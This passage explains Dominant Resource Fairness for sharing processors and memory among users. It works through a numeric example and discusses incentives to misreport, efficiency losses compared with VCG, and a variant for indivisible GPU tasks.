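| Share of all memory per task | 22% | 6% |
| Dominant resource | Memory | Processors |

Let y be the number of tasks for User 1 and z the number for User 2. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, write the problem as making y and z as large as possible under three conditions:

- Processors: y + 3z ≤ 9
- Memory: 4y + z ≤ 18
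- Equal dominant shares: 2y ÷ 9 = z ÷ 3

The third condition makes z equal to two-thirds of y. The processors then run out first, at y = 3 and z = 2. User 1 gets three processors and 12 gigabytes, and User 2 gets six processors and two gigabytes, so each has two-thirds of their dominant resource. If they had split the machines in half, User 1 could have run 2.25 tasks and User 2 1.5 tasks.

Users can't gain by exaggerating their needs, which some do try. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless calculations to qualify. An artificial market in which both users start with half of everything and trade can be cheated. With honest reports, it uses all the processors and memory, and User 2 runs 1.64 tasks. If User 2 claims to need two gigabytes per task instead of one, User 2 runs 1.8 tasks and User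 1 drops from 4.09 to 3.6.

But the DRF allocation doesn't depend on how much users would pay, so it stays the same whatever their tasks are worth. If User 1's tasks are worth $1 each and User 2's are worth $10, DRF produces $23, while giving User 2 everything would produce $30. If the values are reversed, DRF produces $32, while giving User 1 everything would produce $45.

Parkes and colleagues show how much total benefit DRF can lose, counting each user's benefit as the share of their dominant resource they can use. Suppose there are three resources, three specialists who each need a single, different resource, and 97 users who need all three equally. Giving each specialist all of the resource they need would produce a total benefit of 3. DRF gives each of the 100 users 1/98 of their dominant resource, for a total of about 1.02. With m resources, the total can fall to about 1/m of the best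 possible.

They also prove that, in their setting, where nobody pays, DRF shares this worst case with every method that guarantees each user at least the value of an equal split, keeps users from envying each other's shares, or keeps them from gaining by lying. By charging users money, VCG can keep them from gaining by lying and still find the most valuable allocation, but users with small budgets may get nothing.

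Ordinary DRF also assumes that users can run fractions of a task. If two teams each need 64 linked GPUs and there are only 64, giving each team 32 would be fair, but neither could run its task. Parkes and colleagues therefore designed a version that allocates resources for one whole task at a time, keeping the largest share that anyone holds as small as possible. It leaves no resources idle that someone could use and gives everyone at least what an equal split would, but users can sometimes gain by misreporting what their tasks need.
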